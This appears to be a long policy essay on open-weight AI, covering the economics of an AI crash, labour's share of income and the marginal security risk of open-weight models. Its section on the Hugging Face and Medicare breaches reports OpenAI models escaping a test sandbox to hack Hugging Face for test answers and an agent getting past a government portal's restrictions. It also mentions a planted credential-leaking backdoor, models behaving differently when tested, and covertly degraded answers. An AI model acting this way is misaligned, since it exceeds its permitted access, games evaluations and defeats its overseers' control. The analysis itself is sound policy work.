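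The estimated fall in spending depends heavily on how much households cut back for each dollar of wealth they lose. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute also starts from households losing $10 trillion, which would happen if share prices fell from 40 times company earnings to 30 times. He assumes they would spend 2 cents less for each dollar lost, which would reduce spending by $200 billion, or roughly 0.65 percent of GDP. At 5 cents, the reduction would be $500 billion, or about 1.5 percent.

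The higher figures may be more realistic now than they once were. Mitra and Rapach (2026) find in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* that the wealth effect has become stronger over time. They project that falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500 would lead to cuts in spending that are large by historical standards. November's fall of 11 percent was less than half the size of the smallest fall they consider.

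The US economy normally grows by about 2 percent a year, so losing 1 percent over a year would leave it growing slowly. A recession would take something more, such as businesses laying off workers as sales fell and those workers then spending less. Furman told The Wall Street Journal that a 30 percent fall in share prices and a complete halt to data-centre building would not cause a recession on their own, according to Sky News Arabia's *ماذا لو انفجرت فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي في أميركا؟*.

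### Why debt decides how bad a crash gets

The two largest American share crashes of this century had very different effects on the economy. After the dot-com boom, the S&P 500 lost about half its value between 2000 and 2002, but the recession of 2001 lasted only eight months and output barely fell. The index lost 57 percent between 2007 and 2009, while output fell by about 4 percent and unemployment reached 10 percent.

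Debt explains much of the difference. Most dot-com companies had raised money by selling shares, so shareholders took the loss when the companies failed. Telecoms companies had borrowed heavily to lay cables for the internet traffic they expected, and several big ones, including WorldCom, went bankrupt. Their lenders lost a great deal, but the losses did not bring down the banking system.

In 2008, the bad debts were mortgages, which banks had bought with very little of their own money and a lot of short-term loans. When lenders refused to renew those loans, the banks had to sell whatever they could and stopped lending to healthy businesses. Meanwhile, millions of households owed more than their homes were worth.

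The big cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of their earnings, but they increasingly rely on borrowed money. According to the projection in Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, their capital spending will exceed the cash from their operations for the first time in 2026. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, by the finance lecturer Stefan Hepp, estimates the size of each kind of AI debt.

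| Kind of debt | Amount | What the lenders rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of the five largest cloud companies | About $520 billion | Profits from all the companies' businesses |
| Loans for particular projects and data centres | About $250 billion | Rent from the tenants |
| Private credit: loans from investment funds instead of banks | About $200 billion, a rough estimate | Different in each deal |
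| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | About $60 billion | Income from the assets behind them |
| Loans to specialist computing companies | About $35 billion | AI chips and other assets as collateral |

These add up to almost $1.1 trillion. The cloud companies have also signed about $675 billion of leases that have not yet started.

Hepp calculates that if AI shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion, lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or about 6 to 13 percent of the debt in the table. Most of the loss would fall on private-credit funds and on the pension plans and university endowments that invest in them. Many of these lenders don't depend on short-term borrowing, so they could take losses gradually without having to sell everything at once. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also found that the risks to financial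 stability "appear moderate".

Some of the protection might fail in a crash, though. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to borrow $35 billion, buy AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could have the chips sold, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall. But Broadcom's own business depends on AI chips, so it might have to cover the shortfall just as its sales were falling and other lenders were also selling used chips.

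These lenders have more to fear from weak demand for AI than from free models. If free models took a lab's customers, somebody would still have to run those models and might rent the lab's chips to do it. But if people wanted less AI than expected, the chips would lose value no matter who owned them.

A late crash could also hurt them more than an early one. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that loan losses could reach $2 trillion if companies borrow as much as he expects and the boom collapses in about two years, according to Sky News Arabia. That is 14 times Hepp's higher figure. The government might also find it harder to respond than in 2008, because federal debt held by the public is now more than 100 percent of GDP, up from about 35 percent just before that crisis. If free models make investors more cautious before then, as Ball fears, companies will borrow less and the eventual crash could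 be smaller.

According to IBTimes UK, Furman told Krugman and Bernstein that his greatest fear is that companies might lay people off in a recession and then use AI instead of rehiring them. After an ordinary crash, most of the lost jobs would come back as demand recovered. Cheap open-weight models would make it easier for a company short of money to leave those jobs unfilled permanently, even if the lab that had sold it AI went bankrupt.

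## Whether abundant AI would end capitalism

Firms can go bankrupt and lay off millions of people without capitalism ending, as happened in 2008. The structural half of premise 5 is the more drastic claim that free AI would make profits and paid work permanently impossible.

Whether that could happen depends on what capitalism is. For this purpose, it is an economy with four features:

- Private owners hold most productive assets, such as factories, land and computers.
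- Most people live by selling their labour for wages.
- Buyers and sellers set most prices in markets.
- Investors put their money where they expect a profit.

No country has all four in a pure form. Britain's state health service treats patients without charging them, and Britain is still capitalist, so losing one market, even a large one, would not end capitalism. The two main arguments that free AI would do more damage than this are that it would destroy profit, and that it would destroy wages and, with them, firms' customers.

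### AI as a public service

Ball's prediction of "full AI communism" is the best-known version of the argument about profit. In the full post, which onusoz (2026) shared, he says China already proposes this, with AI as "digital public infrastructure". When he worked in government, self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models with a subsidy and then give them away.

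Some supporters of open models do want the state to pay. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call for public money to run open models as well as to train them. They point out that a model is only partly a public good. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold. The weights fit that description, but the chips and electricity needed to run the model don't. They compare open models to a library whose books are free but so numerous that readers have to hire a guide. They want public AI to exist alongside private companies, though, as public and private hospitals do in many countries.

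In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) replies to Ball that "a commodity is not communism". If free models become as good as paid ones, AI becomes a commodity, a product that is much the same whoever sells it. Companies sell other commodities, such as wheat and petrol, for profit. Public goods also don't need a public supplier, since private companies and volunteers produce most open-source software.

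Stout's main example is Linux, a free operating system that does many of the same things as Windows. Linux did not end profit in computing. Android phones and much of the cloud run on it, and companies make money from the apps, advertising and rented computers that go with it. Economists call products that are used together complements. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other.

Linux is an imperfect comparison, because thousands of programmers could improve it a little at a time, while a frontier model requires a huge investment before anyone knows how good it will be. Stout argues that if customers switch to free models, they have decided that the best models are not worth their price. But customers can judge only the models that exist, and they may be happy with a free copy of this year's model and still lose out if nobody can afford to develop next year's. Stout also thinks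 Ball contradicts himself by calling the frontier valuable while expecting investment in it to disappear. Both can be true if developers can't collect enough of that value to cover their costs, which is the usual argument for patents.

Companies have other reasons to fund models that they give away. Bedor notes in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* that Nvidia sells chips whichever model its customers run, and releases open models itself. Google and Meta might give models away to undercut OpenAI's advertising business. *Open-source communism* compares models to programming languages, which big technology companies give away because of what developers build with them. Moonshot also still sells access to K3. Three days after announcing the model, it had so many customers that it stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American.

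These companies may not spend as much on frontier AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do now, so Ball could be right that progress would slow. He could even be right that the state would have to step in, but other companies could still profit from the AI it supplied. The US government already pays for GPS and gives the signal away, and delivery companies and app makers profit from it.

### When another copy costs almost nothing

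Jeremy Rifkin made a broader version of the argument about profit in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014). He argued that technology was pushing marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, towards zero. Competition tends to push prices down to marginal cost. Another copy of a song costs almost nothing to make, so its price should fall to almost nothing, leaving no money to pay for the recording. Rifkin expected the same to happen to energy, education and many manufactured goods. He thought that by about 2050 people would organise most economic life through sharing, and capitalism would survive only in niches.

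Rifkin was right about some products, such as printed encyclopaedias, which Wikipedia replaced. More often, companies found something scarce to charge for. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by roughly 40 percent between 1999 and 2014, then more than doubled in the next ten years because listeners paid for the convenience of streaming. Sharing homes and car rides, which once looked like an alternative to capitalism, became the business of Airbnb and Uber. The date Rifkin predicted is still more than 20 years away, but so far, some companies whose products cost almost nothing to copy have been among the most profitable in history.

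AI fits his theory less well than software does, because each use of a model takes chips and electricity. According to Stratechery, software companies have not had to worry much about this kind of cost for a very long time. In the 2026 interview *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel says that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, costs more than it did three years earlier, although much better chips now exist. He says this is because smarter models make each hour of computing more valuable.

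Even if models were free, the owners of those chips, the power stations that supply them and the land under both could still charge for their use. Private ownership, market prices and investment for profit could all survive, and owning the right assets might pay better than ever. People who own little besides their ability to work would be in a much weaker position.

### Whether machines would end wages

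Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* that the economist David Ricardo dismissed the fear that machines would hurt workers in 1819, but had changed his mind by 1821. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, says in Patel's interview that machines did take the jobs Ricardo was worried about. Yet the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is now higher than at any time except around 2000. As goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on services, which needed workers.

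Whether this happens again depends largely on how easily machines can replace people. Economists often describe this with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily capital and labour replace each other. If σ is below 1, adding one without the other helps little, as when a worker with two hands gets a third hammer. If σ is above 1, capital can increasingly produce output without workers.

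If firms pay for capital and labour according to what one more unit of each adds to output, then

capital's income / labour's income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

As capital grows, labour's share of income shrinks if σ is above 1, which makes the exponent positive, and rises if σ is below 1, which makes it negative. Suppose labour starts with 60 percent of income, and capital grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same.

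| σ | Labour's share afterwards | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 1.6 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 32% | 3.5 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

Even in the last row, wages nearly double. Workers get a smaller share of a much larger total, so a falling labour share doesn't prove that pay is falling.

Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the US. That would explain why wages rose as machines multiplied. He expects this to change once AI and robots can do everything people do. Adding robots would then be useful even without adding workers, and nearly all income would go to the robots' owners.

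AI also changes the formula itself, because it lets capital do tasks that only people could do before. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have studied automation task by task. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose that work and the formula's a rises, but cheaper production can increase demand for the tasks they still do, and new tasks may appear. The average wage is labour's share multiplied by output per worker, so if labour's share fell from 60 to 10 percent, output per worker would have to rise sixfold to keep wages the same.

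Acemoglu and Restrepo are particularly concerned about "so-so" automation, which is good enough to replace workers but barely cheaper than they are, so it raises output very little. Trammell tells Patel that this is possible but unlikely on a large scale, because AI that could take jobs on that scale would probably also make the economy grow fast.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh similarly find that wages can keep rising if some tasks always remain too complex for machines, but collapse if machines can eventually do every task. Wages could also fall before that point if automation outpaces investment, because too many displaced workers would be competing for the remaining tasks.

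Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, uses the principle of comparative advantage to argue that people would still have work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding and 10 times as good at care. Using AI to replace one hour of human care means giving up coding that would take a person 10 hours. A human carer gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave care to people.

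This argument doesn't show that the work would pay enough to live on. If chips became so plentiful that AI could provide an hour of care for $3, a human carer could not charge much more than $3 for the same service. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall for some tasks.

Carers could charge more if customers wanted a human. In an experiment by Imas, people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had, but the premium shrank when there were 500 copies. He thinks the same preference could keep doctors employed to deliver diagnoses and comfort patients, even if AI did everything else.

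Trammell is less hopeful. A Mongolian in 1400 might have predicted that rich descendants would soon have all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they wanted, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. Imas admits that economists don't have the data to settle this.

### Who would buy the output

If people lost their wages, firms would lose many of their customers. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a story about this fear in February 2026, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the preface, Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", according to OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*.

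In Citrini's story, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, while laid-off workers spend less, so sales fall and companies cut more jobs. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 falls 38 percent, and previously reliable borrowers default on their mortgages (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Citrini uses "ghost GDP" to mean output that never circulates among consumers because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods" (Fortune, 2026).

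Investors took it seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested the market's dip that week might have been the first caused partly by self-published fiction. Most economists who replied were unimpressed. In *Good Things Are Good*, Barro considers it implausible that a productivity gain, from AI or anything else, would cause a financial crash.

Albrecht objects that ghost GDP can't exist, because every dollar of output is a dollar of income for somebody. If labour's share fell from 56 to 46 percent, those 10 points would go to the owners of capital, who would spend or invest them. The trading firm Citadel Securities, whose reply Lichtenberg describes, adds that cheaper production lowers prices and so leaves consumers with more to spend.

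Albrecht is right about ghost GDP, but a slump is still possible, because output also equals income in a depression, when both are low. Total demand holds up only if people who gain income increase their spending or investment by about as much as people who lose income cut back. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, warns that the gains may only partly offset the losses if the people who benefit from AI save more.

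Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* gives a worked example of how bad this could get. Workers begin with 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive the other 40 percent and spend 20 cents. On average, households therefore spend 62 cents of each extra dollar (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). They also spend a basic 38 units whatever their income. If nobody invests, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100.

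AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent. The average household now spends only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Lower prices raise basic spending only slightly, to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

A government could prevent this by taxing owners and giving the money to workers. Each dollar it moved would raise spending by 70 cents, so in this example it would have to move about 52 percent of output. All levels of American government now spend a little over a third of output, so the programme would be enormous, though physically possible.

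Owners could also prevent the slump by investing. In Imas's model, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output at its old level. He thinks that is unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. Patel argues that there would be, because AI that could do almost any job would give owners a strong reason to build more data centres and chip factories. Much of the economy's output might then be machines for making more machines, and a smaller part would be things for people to use.

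Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy. For that to happen, labour's share of income would have to collapse, owners would have to run out of things to buy and invest in, and governments would have to do nothing. Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) reprints a passage in which Citadel adds that computing power would also have to be able to expand without limit. If it can't, rising demand for chips makes AI more expensive until people are cheaper for some tasks.

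Governments are more likely to respond to a sudden shock than a gradual one. Imas thinks a quick rise of 2 or 3 percentage points in unemployment would become a national emergency, and the pandemic showed how fast the state can send out money. He is more worried about slow displacement. American phone companies replaced their operators with machines between about 1920 and 1940. Many of the operators ended up in worse-paid work, but there was never a sudden crisis that would have led the government to help them.

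### An economy of owners

If wages disappeared but owners kept spending and investing, the economy would still have three of the four features: private property, market prices and investment for profit. Some people would call this the end of capitalism and others its most extreme form, but business would not have collapsed.

If nearly all income came from capital, the economy would be extremely unequal. About 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. According to Trammell, it is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for wealth. He thinks the figure for incomes might reach about 0.95 in that case. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

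People might then choose to end capitalism even if AI had not made it unworkable. Trammell argues that the main reason to keep private property in a fully automated economy would be to spread power. Without that reason, he argues, the state might as well own all the capital and share out what it produces. He prefers a steep tax on capital, which would not discourage work because hardly anyone would be working. However, owners could easily move their investments to countries with lower taxes.

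Imas suggests a less radical solution, a public investment fund that gives everybody a stake in capital. Alaska already has one, which pays residents a yearly dividend. The companies in such a fund would still compete for profit. All these remedies depend on citizens keeping political power after the economy stops needing their labour, which the theory of gradual disempowerment calls into question.

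### What has happened to jobs and pay

The US shows little sign of mass unemployment so far. The unemployment rate fell to 4 percent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, although employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Hotels, restaurants and bars lost more than 26,000 jobs, and AI does little of that work. Employers have added an average of 70,000 jobs a month so far in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025 but far below the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024. The country needs fewer new jobs than it used to because of tighter immigration rules and retirements.

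The AI boom has created some jobs. Factories added 101,000 and construction firms 95,000 between January and October, partly because of data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

People who lose their jobs are finding it harder to get another. About 28 percent of the unemployed have been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share outside a recession since 1950, according to Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026). Average hourly pay rose 3 percent in the year to November, while annual inflation was 3.8 percent in October, so the average worker could buy slightly less. A broader measure of pay that includes benefits rose 1 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

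The clearest warning is the fall in labour's share of output. In the third quarter, workers received 53 percent of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The average for this decade is about 55.6 percent (UA.News, *Labor’s share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*, 2026). By another measure, which covers the whole economy, workers may get less than half of all income in 2026 for the first time since 1929 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

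The production function predicts this fall in labour's share if machines are becoming better substitutes for people. But AI is not the only possible cause. According to Lichtenberg, the economic historian Robert Allen thinks that American and British wages have lagged behind growth since the early 1970s. Imas, however, mentions research that finds no long-run fall in labour's share once the accounting is consistent. The decline is also slower than the collapse claim implies. Even if labour's share fell by one percentage point every year, it would still be 43 percent in 2036.

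Young people in jobs that AI does well are likely to be among the first to suffer. Imas told Patel that AI might be having a small effect on junior software developers, whose hiring was growing more slowly than before, while demand for senior developers was, if anything, rising. In the economy as a whole, he said, "you really have to squint to see anything happening".

Students seem more worried. Enrolment in US computer science programmes fell in 2026. The decline is weak evidence about jobs because it reflects what students expect, and many of them have read the same alarming headlines. It could even make entry-level programmers scarcer in four years.

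Displacement may still speed up. Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs while companies adopt it, UA.News reports. That is roughly 10 million of about 160 million American workers. Spread over ten years, it would be a million people a year, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million in a normal month. If all 10 million lost their jobs in one year and none found new work, unemployment would rise from 4 percent to about 10 percent, which is close to Citrini's figure. AI could therefore cause a severe crisis without doing every job, if it displaced people much faster than they could find new work.

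### Who gains when the model is free

Openness has little effect on whether AI can do a job, but it has a large effect on who gets the money saved. Suppose a law firm replaces ten clerks, who together cost $600,000 a year, with either a closed or an open-weight model. With the closed model, it might pay the developer $300,000 and save the other $300,000. With the open-weight model on rented chips, it might pay $100,000 and save $500,000, some of which would go to clients if competitors' lower fees led the firm to cut its own.

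Many companies were already making this kind of switch, from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones, before K3 came out, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Lower prices can also lead to some extra job losses. If a clerk's work is worth $60,000 a year, a firm has no reason to automate it for $70,000 but a strong reason to do so for $10,000.

Free models might slightly reduce inequality in an economy where income comes mainly from owning assets. AI labs often stay private for years while they grow, so most people can't buy their shares, and free models reduce the profits that go to the early investors who can. But much of that money would go instead to companies that own chips or use AI, and rich people own most of the shares in those companies too.

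## How much of the danger comes from openness

Closed models can replace clerks too, so openness would cause only part of the job losses from AI. The same goes for hacking, fraud and most of the other dangers in the collapse claim. Measuring how much openness adds requires comparing a world with open-weight models to a realistic world without them.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open-weight model is the harm its release adds beyond what closed models, older models and ordinary tools already allow. The idea entered the debate mainly through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that anyone studying a possible misuse should first describe the threat and the existing risk and defences. The researcher should then look for evidence that open models increase the risk, assess how easily defences could adapt, and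 state any assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six incomplete.

Suppose criminals with AI break into 1,000 companies a year. Without open-weight models, they would still break into 700 of them, using closed models, stolen accounts and ordinary hacking tools. Open models would then account for 300 of the 1,000 break-ins. If defenders also used open models to prevent 200 other break-ins a year, removing those models would reduce the total by only 100.

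The 700 is hard to estimate because "without open-weight models" can mean several things. If American companies stopped publishing weights, Chinese ones could continue. If every company stopped, people would still have the models they had already downloaded, and attackers could steal a developer's weights, trick a closed model or buy access through a reseller. The phrase could also mean a world that never had open weights, which no policy can now produce.

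Marginal risk also changes over time. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged it high for fake sexual images of real people but low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no criminals who had succeeded with open models. The judgement about software flaws is out of date now that attackers run whole break-ins with DeepSeek's models.

Judging releases one at a time can hide how much risk they add together. If each of 12 releases raises the overall risk by 5 percent, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by about 80 percent. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn about this. Some companies' safety policies make the problem worse. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

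Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the danger comes from openness. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed ones. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that openness increases the risk of systemic failures or of people losing control of AI, but few researchers have tried to measure either.

### Who a restriction delays

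Keeping a model closed delays both attackers and defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this as a race to find a substitute, such as stolen weights or a comparable foreign model. If members of a group find substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, the share of the group still without one after t years is e^(−λt).

In Commey's example, sophisticated attackers wait about a year on average to get something as good as the closed model, and ordinary defenders wait about 17 months (rates of 0.95 and 0.70 per year). After one year, 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still be waiting. Publishing the model at the start would therefore have given access to a larger share of the defenders than of the attackers.

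Petty criminals can't steal weights or copy a closed model, so a public release gives them an ability they might not have got any other way. The harm they do with it could outweigh the benefit to defenders.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 44 percent of them, while giving defenders the model first did best in 31 percent, keeping it closed in 18 percent, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. Keeping the model closed did best in 8 percent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32 percent with wider ones, so the result depends heavily on facts that nobody has measured.

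### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models for hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face's investigators had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. The investigators then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Using their own servers also kept the passwords and other credentials in the records from leaving the company.

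The case shows that keeping weights closed is not enough to prevent a serious attack. It also shows that safeguards can hinder a victim, and that an open-weight model can be a useful fallback.

The episode doesn't prove that open models are safer. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model involved. If the model's weights had been public, nobody could have done that, and anyone could have repeated the test with worse precautions. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed ones. Commey adds that nobody has compared how well different models handle the same records. A closed model with its filters relaxed for approved investigators might have done just as well, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams special access.

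An OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June. It was looking up public spending on medicines during an internal test when it bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It saw internal file names and unpublished totals, but the portal held no individual records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told the government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government had not detected the breach and that an investigation will examine why.

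Australia learned of the breach because OpenAI had records of what its agent did. If somebody had run an open-weight agent on a private computer, Australia might never have found out. But the records helped Australia only after OpenAI had checked them and reported what it found, which took about three months.

Openness played no part in causing either breach. It matters much more for a worm that carries its own model, since the attacker must be able to copy the weights. Fraud is in between, because criminals can use open or closed models.

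### The July letter and Amodei's reply

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter supporting open weights, came out eight days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It had 25 signatories at first. The copy Microsoft published lists more than 200, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than a few companies can. They expect outside researchers to notice faults that a closed model's developer might miss. They also want competition, which lowers prices and keeps customers from depending on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

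Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation, the training of a model on huge numbers of another model's answers.

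Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while defending against it would take years. Defenders couldn't send out a fix overnight, as software developers can.

The signatories' argument is stronger on hacking, and the Hugging Face investigation supports it. But free models do little to speed up installing fixes, which is often the slowest part of defence.

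Both sides would profit if their position prevailed. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, cloud companies rent out those chips, and many of the other signatories want cheaper AI for their own products. OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models but also publishes open-weight ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so competition from free models limits what it can charge, and controls on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese rivals. Amodei says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal.

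Better measurements would help more than guessing at motives. Commey lists several measurements nobody has, including how quickly attackers find substitutes, how many new attackers a public release creates, and how often filters block legitimate defensive work.

### Many small failures or a few large ones

If open models disappeared, more organisations would depend on a few AI companies. Brooks, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people can't inspect, adapt or control the services they use.

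In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could make the company's models secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. He wants a well-funded research commons where independent scientists could work on frontier AI. He co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the July letter.

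Governments can also cut off access to a closed model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, US export controls made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models from June 12 to July 1. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working during those 19 days.

The collapse claim depends on how many organisations fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run different models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. On average, ten fail each year, probably at different times. If all 1,000 rent the same closed model, with the same 1 percent chance of failing, they all fail at once in an average of one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. The average number of failures is the same, but the shared failure is far more likely to overwhelm the people who do repairs.

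Open weights help only if the hospitals use different models. Kapoor and colleagues expected customers to adapt open models in different ways, which would make a shared failure less likely. But Tse and colleagues point out that many products may be built on a few open base models, so one hidden flaw could affect them all. Each owner would then have to install the fix.

Anyone who runs a model locally is also responsible for securing it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which researchers hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models. When the input contained a secret trigger, the model revealed a software project's credentials. A large bank may be able to check for tampered files and monitor its own copy, but a small clinic may be safer having a competent provider run the model.

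*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recognises that some models might enable severe misuse if open, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if closed.

### Bans, delays and testing

In July, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. A ban would limit law-abiding companies' access to near-frontier AI (premise 1), but criminals could still download the models. As Amodei points out, the bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Those businesses would pay more for AI and lose a tool they might need after an attack. A ban might slightly reduce the risk of a crash under premise 5, because American labs would face less competition from free models.

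Delaying a release, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, gives defenders time and so targets premise 4. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender puts protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the defender deploys, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the delay in years. Commey's example sets μ at 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average, and sets λ at 0.95. A two-week delay then succeeds only about 9 percent of the time, and a six-month delay about 60 percent. Even an endless delay succeeds only 72 percent of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

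Attackers could get around a delayed release by stealing the weights or using another lab's model. The delay hurts defenders who don't get early access. ORF Middle East counts roughly 150 organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and notes that a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta has little chance of joining. Commey suggests tying a release to milestones, such as tested fixes for important software, instead of a fixed date.

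Pre-release testing could keep the most dangerous models out of circulation, which would make premises 1 and 3 less likely to hold. For open-weight models, testers have to measure what an attacker could do after removing the safeguards. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it retrained a copy of gpt-oss for malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

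Careful testing of open-weight models is still rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards, and most met none.

Developers could evade mandatory testing by working in countries that don't require it, so Amodei accepts that China would have to take part. Testing takes time and scarce experts, which small developers are least able to spare. It can also miss dangers, since models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

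### Where US proposals stand

No US law requires such tests. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking leading labs to give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*. The programme is voluntary and apparently excludes open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). It therefore misses the models for which early testing matters most, although CAISI has tested some Chinese ones separately.

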